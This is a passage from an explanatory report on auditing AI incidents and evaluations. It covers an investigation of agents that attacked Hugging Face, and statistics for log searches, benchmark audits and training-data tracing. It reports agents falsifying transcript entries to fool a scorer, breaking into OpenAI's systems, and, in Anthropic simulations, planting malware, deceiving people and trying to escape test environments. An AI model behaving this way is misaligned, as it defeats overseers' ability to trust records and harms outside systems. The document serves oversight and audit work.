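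The rebuilt times are good enough for an hourly account of the attack but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first. In one transcript, an agent seemed to have falsified an entry before the message board existed. METR suspects that the estimated time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry wasn't a falsification.

### Falsified entries

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their exercises. Some found ways to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, the recorded result did not fit the recorded command.

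Tracing messages would not have exposed these entries, because a transcript can contain both a real message and a false result. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed them either, because it reveals later changes to stored entries, and these were already false when the system stored them. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

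METR also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. It acknowledges that a sufficiently skilful agent might leave no evidence in the transcript, but the cases it found were far less skilful, and it would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable for the week METR studied but weaker for the following days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and may have gained new ways to alter logs.

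People could have altered the transcripts too. OpenAI attested that it had given the investigators unredacted copies, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The tracing test offers some support for this because it would probably have revealed the removal of many messages, but it would not have revealed the removal of a passage of reasoning between two messages.

### Relying on AI analysts

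Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that nobody could have understood the events without relying heavily on AI tools.

These analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one analyst described an agent submitting malicious code under an innocent label, but the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

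GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. They checked samples of its work by hand, which was difficult because both the transcripts and the analysts' reports were hard to follow.

The scan for falsified entries missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the count of 96 is probably too low. The size of the undercount depends on the catch rate, the share of real cases that a search finds. If the scan caught 80% of cases, the true number would be about 120, or 9% of the transcripts. If it caught half, the number would be about 190, or 15%.

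Investigators can estimate what share of falsifications a search catches by planting known ones in the records and counting how many it finds. The planted falsifications need to resemble the real ones, because a search that finds every crude falsification may still miss subtle ones.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a search with a catch rate of 50% goes through 10,000 runs and finds no breach. If a share $r$ of such runs contains a breach, the search should find 10,000 × 0.5 × $r$ breaches on average. The probability of finding none is roughly $e$ (about 2.718) raised to minus that average, and it drops to 5% when the average is 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore

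$$r = \frac{3}{10{,}000 \times 0.5} = 0.0006$$

or 6 breaches per 10,000 runs. A perfect search of the same runs would lower the limit to 3 per 10,000.

The limit applies only to the runs searched. If the tester did another 100 runs and lost the transcripts, all 100 could contain a breach, and a cautious auditor would have to allow for about 106 breaches instead of six. Perfecting the search of the surviving transcripts would reduce that total only to 103, while recovering and searching the lost ones would bring it back to about six. For a claim such as "no run reached the internet", the auditor should therefore look for missing records before spending much effort on a better search.

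The calculation is also useless without a believable catch rate. A transcript search has a catch rate of zero for falsification that leaves no evidence in the transcript, so no number of clean transcripts can produce a meaningful limit. METR therefore had to rely on its argument about intermediate attempts.

### Using two searches to estimate what both missed

An investigator who has no known cases to plant can compare two searches. Suppose one search finds 40 suspicious runs, another finds 30, and 20 runs appear on both lists. The second search caught 20 of the 40 runs on the first list, so its catch rate seems to be 50%. If its 30 runs are half of all the cases, the total is 60. In general,

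$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found, $m$ is the number on both lists and $N$ is the estimated total. The two lists contain 50 different runs, so about ten cases remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

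The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a case on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. If neither search receives some of the transcripts with cases in them, the lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose there are 100 cases, but 40 are in transcripts that neither search received. The searches could produce lists of 40 and 30 from the remaining 60, with 20 cases in common, and the estimate would be 60. If two independent searches of all 100 cases produced lists of the same lengths, they would have only about 12 cases in common, and the formula would give the right total.

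The same thing happens when both searches cover every transcript but tend to miss the same difficult cases. This is likely if they use the same AI model, so an investigator should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Searches that work in different ways are more informative. METR ran one scan for hidden communication channels and another for attempts to delete messages, and the second scan found a hidden channel that the first had missed.

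Both searches must also be for the same thing. OpenAI's two selections of transcripts had roughly 180 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 1,900. That total means little, because OpenAI selected one set for signs of intrusion and the other for use of the message board.

### Who set the limits

OpenAI decided which events the investigators could study. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

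The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. It was an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't restart the model from points in the old transcripts, which is how Anthropic had tested its explanation of the Irregular breaches.

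In July METR had published a list of the access that a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises. The investigators received only some of it:

| What METR had called for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, which they could study only at OpenAI's offices |
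| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The New York Times report that The Indian Express republished also quotes critics. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in at OpenAI itself probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued AI companies could provide access without giving up their intellectual property, as the nuclear and aircraft industries do.

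Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected to the need for OpenAI's permission. They pointed out, in comments reported by Common Dreams, that the only people known to have examined the incident had the company's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators addressed such concerns in the report, writing that they took no payment apart from the free credits and that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

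They admitted that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions. They also said OpenAI had answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked.

The reply is fairly persuasive about the investigators' honesty, particularly because they published the finding that their first transcripts held less than a third of the relevant activity. But it doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection. A set of records can contain 90% of one week's activity on one message board and still leave out most of a two-month incident, and sampling messages from that week would not show that the rest was missing.

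OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also used METR and Redwood's work in its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than if the teams had worked independently. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope the two organisations had agreed.

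## Repeating an evaluation whose record is missing

Larkfield has no transcripts to search, but it has a saved model, so it could run the hacking tests again. Auditors call this reperformance.

Larkfield might want a repeat test to confirm Brack's score of 62%, to get a new measurement of the model, or to show that Brack did the work it had promised. A new measurement requires only the model and a sound set of tasks. Confirming the old score also requires recreating Brack's conditions closely. A repeat test can't show what Brack's staff did in January, because careless testing can produce the same score as careful testing.

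### Recreating the original conditions

Larkfield needs the same checkpoint (the saved copy of the model), tasks, instructions, tools, budget and scoring. If it can't recover one of these, the repeat supports a narrower conclusion:

| Missing | What the repeat can still show |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | How a different model performs on Brack's tasks |
| Tasks | How the model performs on similar tasks |
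| Instructions | How it performs with new wording |
| Tools | How it performs with tools that may be better or worse than Brack's |
| Budget | Which budgets produce a score near 62% |
| Scoring | How many new attempts succeed by a new standard |

A lost checkpoint is the biggest obstacle to repeating an evaluation, because a later version of the model may have different abilities or may have learned the tasks in training since the first test. METR had this problem at OpenAI, where it couldn't run the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

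The tasks may exist but belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and can see all but 50 of those 300. An outsider who wanted to repeat a FrontierMath test would need the cooperation of OpenAI or of Epoch, the research institute that built the benchmark.

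A new harness can change the score considerably. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o passed between 40% and 67% of the same 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the harness. But the sample is small, and two of the 15 results changed when one set-up was rerun as it was, so some of the spread is probably noise.

The evidence is better for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding models ten times at each setting on 500 tasks. One model averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Another scored about 64% at both settings tried, so Larkfield couldn't apply a standard correction for a temperature it didn't know.

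A missing record of the budget is easier to work around. Larkfield can test the model at several budgets and compare those budgets with Brack's invoices for computing time. If the model reaches 62% only at a budget far larger than the invoices could cover, the old score is doubtful, unless Brack also used machines it didn't bill for.

Epoch encountered several of these gaps in 2025. OpenAI had reported that its model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, but Epoch's own run gave 11%, according to Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods." Epoch therefore couldn't tell from its own run whether 32% was correct under OpenAI's conditions.

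Many older reports will leave the same gaps. In early 2026, the US standards institute NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and described consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### If the repeat gives 55%

Suppose Larkfield recovers all six things and the model passes 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55%, where Brack reported 124. Each score has some random error. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference, is

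$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The gap of 7 points is only 1.4 times as large, and chance would produce a gap of at least that size about 15% of the time. The repeat therefore doesn't contradict Brack's score. It doesn't confirm it very strongly either, because the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −3 to 17 points.

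This formula treats the two runs as if they had used separate sets of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question when both runs used the same ones. Larkfield can do this because Brack's spreadsheet has a pass or fail for each task. If $b$ tasks changed from pass to fail, $c$ changed from fail to pass, and there are $n$ tasks in total, the standard error is

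$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose 20 tasks changed from pass to fail and 6 changed from fail to pass. The standard error is 2.5 points, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If 45 tasks got worse and 31 got better, the gap is still 7 points, but the standard error is 4.3 and chance could reasonably explain it. A leftover spreadsheet that looks unimportant could therefore settle whether the two scores conflict.

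Larkfield should also repeat the test more than once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Scores on a set of 200 tasks would usually vary more than scores on their 500. If Larkfield ran the test ten times and every score fell between 52% and 58%, Brack's 62% would probably have come from different conditions.

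Averaging repeated answers can reduce the noise a lot. On a coding benchmark of 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a standard error of about 4 points for a question-by-question comparison, or 1–2 points with averaging. But Larkfield can average only its own runs, which doesn't reduce the noise in Brack's single run.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If Brack built its 200 tasks from 40 practice networks, a model that does not understand one network may fail all five of its tasks, and the true error will be larger than calculated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper treats each group of related questions as a single unit.

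The 62% could also refer to either the model's success rate on Brack's 200 tasks or its success rate on hacking tasks of that kind. In guidance summarised by ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. The two rates could differ by several points even if Brack's score is exactly right for its 200 tasks.

### If the repeat gives 62%

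A matching score would be some evidence that Brack ran the original test, but a tester who knew how similar models had performed might have guessed a plausible number. If such guesses are typically wrong by about 10 points, a repeat would land within 5 points of a guess about 36% of the time, compared with about 69% for an honest score. A match would therefore only about double the odds that Brack ran the test.

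Agreement on individual tasks is much harder to fake. If someone at Brack had made up the spreadsheet by assigning 124 passes at random, its entries would match a repeat with the same number of passes on about 53% of tasks. A match on 85% would be strong evidence against that kind of fabrication, although someone who knew which tasks were hard could produce a closer match than random assignment would.

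Even honest runs of the same evaluation won't match perfectly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the results of rerunning tasks that AI agents had already attempted. Tasks recorded as passes tended to score lower when rerun and tasks recorded as failures tended to score higher, so the average barely changed. One model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time. Larkfield could estimate how much agreement to expect by comparing its own repeats with one another.

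A close match on every task would not show whether Brack kept its other promises. Brack might have run the test three times and reported the best score, skipped a promised review for cheating, or left the internet connection open. Both runs could also share a fault. If the scoring program accepted a trivial shortcut in January, it will accept the same shortcut in October.

### Audits of the tasks

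If Larkfield can't run the model at all, experts can still check Brack's tasks and scoring rules. This audit repeats only part of the evaluation, because it reconsiders what should count as success but doesn't rerun the model's attempts. Three large audits in 2026 found serious faults in widely used tests.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model has solved each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, mostly tests that demanded details or functions the problem description didn't mention.

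The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 59% of the 138 it covered and 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered problems that models often fail, and tests that reject correct answers cause such failures. The true share of faulty problems could be higher than 16% because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Those problems probably have fewer tests that reject correct answers, since o3 solved them consistently, but they could have tests that accept wrong ones.

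OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a software change that the problem description didn't require. Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so both problems can go unnoticed in the final percentage.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27% of the benchmark, while human engineers put the number at 249, or 34%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

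These percentages use the whole benchmark as the denominator, which avoids the problem in the earlier audit. They count every unflagged task as sound, so they're too low if the filter missed any faults. OpenAI also reports that the best models had reached 80.3% on the same tasks. Even if a model solved every sound task, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from tasks that one of the reviews judged broken. Some of those tasks had tests that let incomplete answers pass, but the score alone doesn't show how the models passed the others.

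Epoch checked FrontierMath more completely. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, before a thorough human review. In June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the full original set of 350. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

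Epoch also publishes its full prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem, the time limits and the exact software versions. Brack's nine-page report would have been far more useful if it had included this information.

An audit could correct Brack's score without transcripts. If experts found 20 tasks that nobody could pass, Larkfield could remove them and recalculate the score as 124 out of 180, or 69%. Tasks with lenient scoring are a bigger problem because, although Larkfield could remove them too, the spreadsheet wouldn't show which of their passes were real.

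### The case for reading transcripts

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score can't show what a test measured unless someone examines how the agent behaved. An agent may pass a hacking exercise because it found the answer in a blog post, or fail because a tool broke or it refused to take part. It can also reach the right result through a dangerous action that doesn't affect its score.

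Researchers tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They used AI judges to search the logs of 13 models and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

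Removing the flawed half of the tasks was bound to roughly double the average score, because those tasks had contributed almost no successes. Kirgis and colleagues had also started from tasks that nearly every model failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Their finding that half of the tasks were flawed doesn't depend on the doubling, and the logs helped them find the flaws.

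Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing benchmarks can't replace reading logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. SWE-bench Verified supports their argument, since three experts checked each problem before its release and still missed many faults.

A test is supposed to predict what an agent can do elsewhere, so how it succeeds matters. An agent that copies the answer from a blog post hasn't shown that it can break into anything. Others argue that only results matter, since an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. This argument has some merit for hacking tests, because real attackers take shortcuts too.

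The most practical objection to log analysis is that AI judges must read most of the logs, which costs money and introduces new errors. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a behaviour in a transcript is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than running extra tests. They may be a little optimistic about the judges, given the mistakes that METR's AI analysts made at OpenAI, and several of them work for organisations that build log-analysis software. Even so, an imperfect reading of the transcripts can reveal a shortcut that scores alone would not.

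If they're right, Larkfield can treat 62% as a pass rate but not as a measure of hacking ability. A repeat would partly solve this by producing new transcripts. If reviewers found that 20 of the new passes came from answers left in the test environment, some of Brack's passes probably did too. But if Brack's runs had internet access and the repeat doesn't, shortcuts that depended on the internet won't reappear.

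### Simulating an incident

A repeat can also help explain a single event. Anthropic had the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, but one run couldn't show how often the model would behave that way, so Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. The exercise included a realistic but fake internet. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

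The company counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In tests of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of them. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

Anthropic doubts that these rates predict what the models would do in real situations. The auditor was looking for ways to make the models misbehave, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a deployed model meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In the real cyber tests, Anthropic had found incidents in only a tiny share of runs, although most of those runs presumably didn't involve an impossible task.

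A deeper problem is that in every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. If an AI-written message gave the simulation away, the model's conclusion was reasonable, and its behaviour may not carry over to a real network. But during the original incident, which was real, Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation. The simulation can't distinguish a model that correctly recognises a fake from one that assumes everything is fake.

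The ranking of models also changed between scenarios. In a separate simulation of coding work, Mythos 5 tried to escape the test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried most often, in 70% of runs, although its rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise was only 27%.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. This doesn't cast doubt on the real attack, because that attack involved OpenAI's models. An Opus 4.8 variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the simplified attack in 38% of runs.

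## Tracing training data and annotation work

Rerunning a test shows how a model behaves, but not which data went into it. The obvious place to look is the publisher's description of the model, but most publishers say very little there. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% named a training dataset, and 29.6% named a base model, the existing model the publisher had started from.

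These figures count entries in optional fields on a public web page. Hugging Face doesn't verify the entries, so some may be wrong, and a publisher who left a field blank may still have good private records. The count also gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a major release. Fewer than 8% of the models had received any "likes" from users, and models that developers offer only as a paid service don't appear. The 7.1% therefore measures what an outsider can learn from public labels, and a developer such as Larkfield may have much better records.

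Even a declared dataset can be hard to find. Jewitt and colleagues counted 12,514 different dataset names cited for the more popular models and their ancestors, but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site.

### Audits of published datasets

Some researchers have audited published datasets to find out what they contain. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used in training Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus point out, however, that nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset.

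The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project on the origins of AI datasets, examined the datasets' licences. According to Jewitt and colleagues, it found that many datasets had no explicit licence and some hosting pages listed more permissive terms than the creators had intended.

Jewitt and colleagues examined 1,015 datasets whose pages named one of three common permissive licences, and found the full licence text in only 3.5% of them. They also searched for the copyright notices of the few fully documented datasets in models that public records linked to those datasets. The notice was missing in 42 of the 58 links (72%), so a developer who finds no notice in a contractor's model can't conclude that the contractor avoided the dataset.

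### Searching a copy of the data

An investigator who has the dataset can search it directly. Comparing checksums quickly finds identical items but misses copies that differ by even one character. Investigators therefore often break a text into overlapping runs of words and count how many also occur in the dataset.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, used runs of 13 tokens to find texts that OLMo 2 had not seen in training. OLMo 2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data. For each candidate text, the researchers calculated

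$$\eta = \frac{\text{distinct runs that also occur in the training data}}{\text{all distinct runs in the text}}$$

and accepted the text as unseen only if $\eta$ was below 20%. The accepted texts had an average overlap of 5.31%. An earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%, so some of its "unseen" texts may have been largely copies of training data.

The main weakness of this method is that it can miss reworded text. A text of 100 words contains 88 runs of 13 consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle breaks 13 of these runs and leaves 85% intact, but changing every thirteenth word, seven words in total, breaks them all. The same seven changes would leave 79% of three-word runs intact, but shorter runs match by accident more often.

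Overlap can also be hard to interpret. No candidate text passed the 20% filter for scientific papers from arXiv or for a collection of mathematical proofs and code. The candidates may have been in the training data in some other form, or authors in these fields may reuse a lot of wording.

Larkfield could use both kinds of matching on the work it bought from Osier. Exact matching would show whether the 40,000 requests Osier returned were the ones Larkfield had sent. Near-duplicate matching would find pairs of requests that differ by only a word or two. If Osier had labeled the two requests differently in many of these pairs for no apparent reason, its annotators were probably careless or working from unclear rules.

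### Testing for a single document

Often the investigator has the model but not its training data. A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, and training on the text usually raises those probabilities. Membership inference looks for this increase in order to judge whether a particular item was in the training data. The basic statistic is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens in document $d$:

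$$L(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A model can easily predict a cliché whether or not it has seen that exact text, so a high value alone doesn't show that the model trained on a document. Some tests therefore subtract the value that a reference model gives to the same document. Ideally, the reference model is identical except that it never trained on the document.

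Shi and colleagues compared 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models. They scored each test by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best tests averaged only 0.68. One of these, among the simplest, compares the model's predictions with how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the text.

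Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report a more revealing experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran a late training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, keeping the original data and order but replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They had matched these documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and they inserted one from each pair at random. The model from the Allen Institute's original run served as the reference, which is a better reference than any ordinary investigator would have.

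Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the model saw a new document once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But when the researchers set the threshold so that the test misidentified 1% of unseen documents as inserted, it identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The typical gain was smaller than the normal variation between documents.

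Some documents are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition also makes detection easier. The test detected 79% of arXiv papers that the model was trained on eight times, although this estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

A test with a false-positive rate of 1% can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data. If the test catches 3.8% of those, it would correctly flag about eight documents and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

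### Why the false-positive rate is hard to know

Banaei and colleagues could set their threshold at 1% because they knew which documents the model hadn't seen, which an investigator in a real dispute usually doesn't know. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that this makes such tests unfit as proof. To accuse a developer fairly, an investigator has to show that the model would be unlikely to produce the same result if it had never trained on the text. Measuring that likelihood directly would require retraining the model many times without the text.

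A method for detecting training data can't be reliably tested by comparing training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, because the two sets also differ in age. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem with a well-known test. The test reached an AUC of about 0.7 at separating old Wikipedia articles that the model had trained on from newer ones, but its AUC was close to 0.5 on articles from the same period. When the old training articles were replaced with old articles that the model had never seen, the AUC was again about 0.7, which showed that the test had been detecting the articles' age.

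Unpublished drafts by the same writer are also a flawed comparison. Once an article is public, other people quote and discuss it. A model trained on those discussions can predict the article more easily than the drafts, even if it never trained on the article itself.

Unseen texts that resemble the training data also cause false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged close neighbours of training items. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that the model had never seen gained 0.042 per token in log-probability, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Adding a paper itself to the training data raised this by only another 0.023.

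Zhang and colleagues do accept some forms of proof. A data owner can pick a marker at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$ and put it in the data before anyone else receives it. Later, the owner checks how highly the model ranks this marker among all the possible ones. If the model never trained on the marked data, the probability that the marker is in the top $k$ is at most

$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

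so a marker that comes first out of 1,000 would be a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 tries. Larkfield could have used such markers to find out whether Osier had trained a model of its own on Larkfield's confidential requests, but it would have needed to add them before sending the data. Another option is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

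The argument is convincing for large commercial models, which are extremely expensive to train and whose training data is secret. It is weaker for a small outsourced job. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model using a relatively small dataset, costs far less than training from scratch. A developer with the base model and the disputed data could fine-tune several copies with the data and several without it, then measure the false-positive rate. It would still have to guess any training settings the contractor had not disclosed.

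### Testing for a whole collection

Small effects are easier to detect when they are consistent across many documents. Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular collection. The investigator needs the suspect collection and a comparison collection of the same kind that the model was definitely not trained on. The investigator splits both in half, calculates several membership scores for each text in the first halves, and fits a simple formula that gives the most useful scores more weight. The investigator then applies the formula to the second halves and tests whether the two collections differ by more than chance would explain.

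Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Their method detected the training data in every part of the collection they tested, using about 1,000 passages for each, and it produced no false positives when they compared two sets that were not in the training data. However, they counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. Even under ideal conditions, that threshold would lead to false accusations against one in ten innocent developers.

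A collection can be much smaller if the investigator has close matches for its documents. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real training, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across pairs. In the OLMo 2 experiment $d$ was 0.71, so $n$ is just over 12 and the investigator needs 13 pairs. With a worse reference model, $d$ is smaller and the number rises:

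| Reference model | Single documents caught at 1% false positives, with a threshold for each source | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same training run without the inserted documents | 16.5% | 13 |
| Official recipe with the data in a different order | 8.2% | 14 |
| Published model from before this training stage | 2.8% | 87 |

These numbers come from one small model and unusually well-matched documents. The method can fail completely when the documents are poorly matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not have helped, because adding documents doesn't remove the difference between the two sources.

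*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods under more realistic conditions on 25 models, including specialised medical and Polish-language models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. Maini and colleagues' method was correct in 28 of 32 cases in one part of the study, where the researchers had a suitable comparison set and 2,000 documents from each source.

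The other two methods don't need a real comparison set, but they did worse. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a language model to generate an artificial one. This method was right in only 12 of the 32 cases, probably because 2,000 documents were too few to train that model well. CoDeC, which checks whether examples from the same collection help the model being tested predict a text, was right in 16, but only because it labeled every case "trained on" and that was true of half of them.

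A developer that outsources fine-tuning can create a good comparison set in advance by randomly choosing which examples to send and keeping the rest. If the finished model predicts the sent examples no better than the withheld ones, the contractor may not have used the sent examples.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

The developer may also want to know whether the contractor started from the agreed base model or from one that was cheaper, or that its licence didn't allow. If it can only send prompts to the finished model, it can compare the answers with those of the claimed base. In Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the statistic is the share of $T$ random prompts for which models $f$ and $g$ choose the same next token:

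$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big)$$

Unrelated models agree fairly often, so the tester also measures agreement with a group of control models. If the delivered model agrees with its claimed base on 60% of prompts but with no control on more than 40%, the higher agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs that the method identified as related really were, and it found 80–90% of all related pairs.

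A newer method sorts open-ended answers into a fixed set of decisions before comparing them, because fine-tuning can change a model's wording without changing its meaning. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports that the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated their method on models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. A dishonest contractor could alter the answers to reduce the similarity. Conversely, similar training data can make unrelated models agree more than expected from the controls.

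Direct access to the weights gives stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights, and it correctly identified every related pair among 21 models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that downloads only a small sample of the weights. In a trial, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. This is a good result, but the trial was small. Even if the comparisons were independent, a tool that makes false matches 1% of the time would make none in 107 comparisons about a third of the time.

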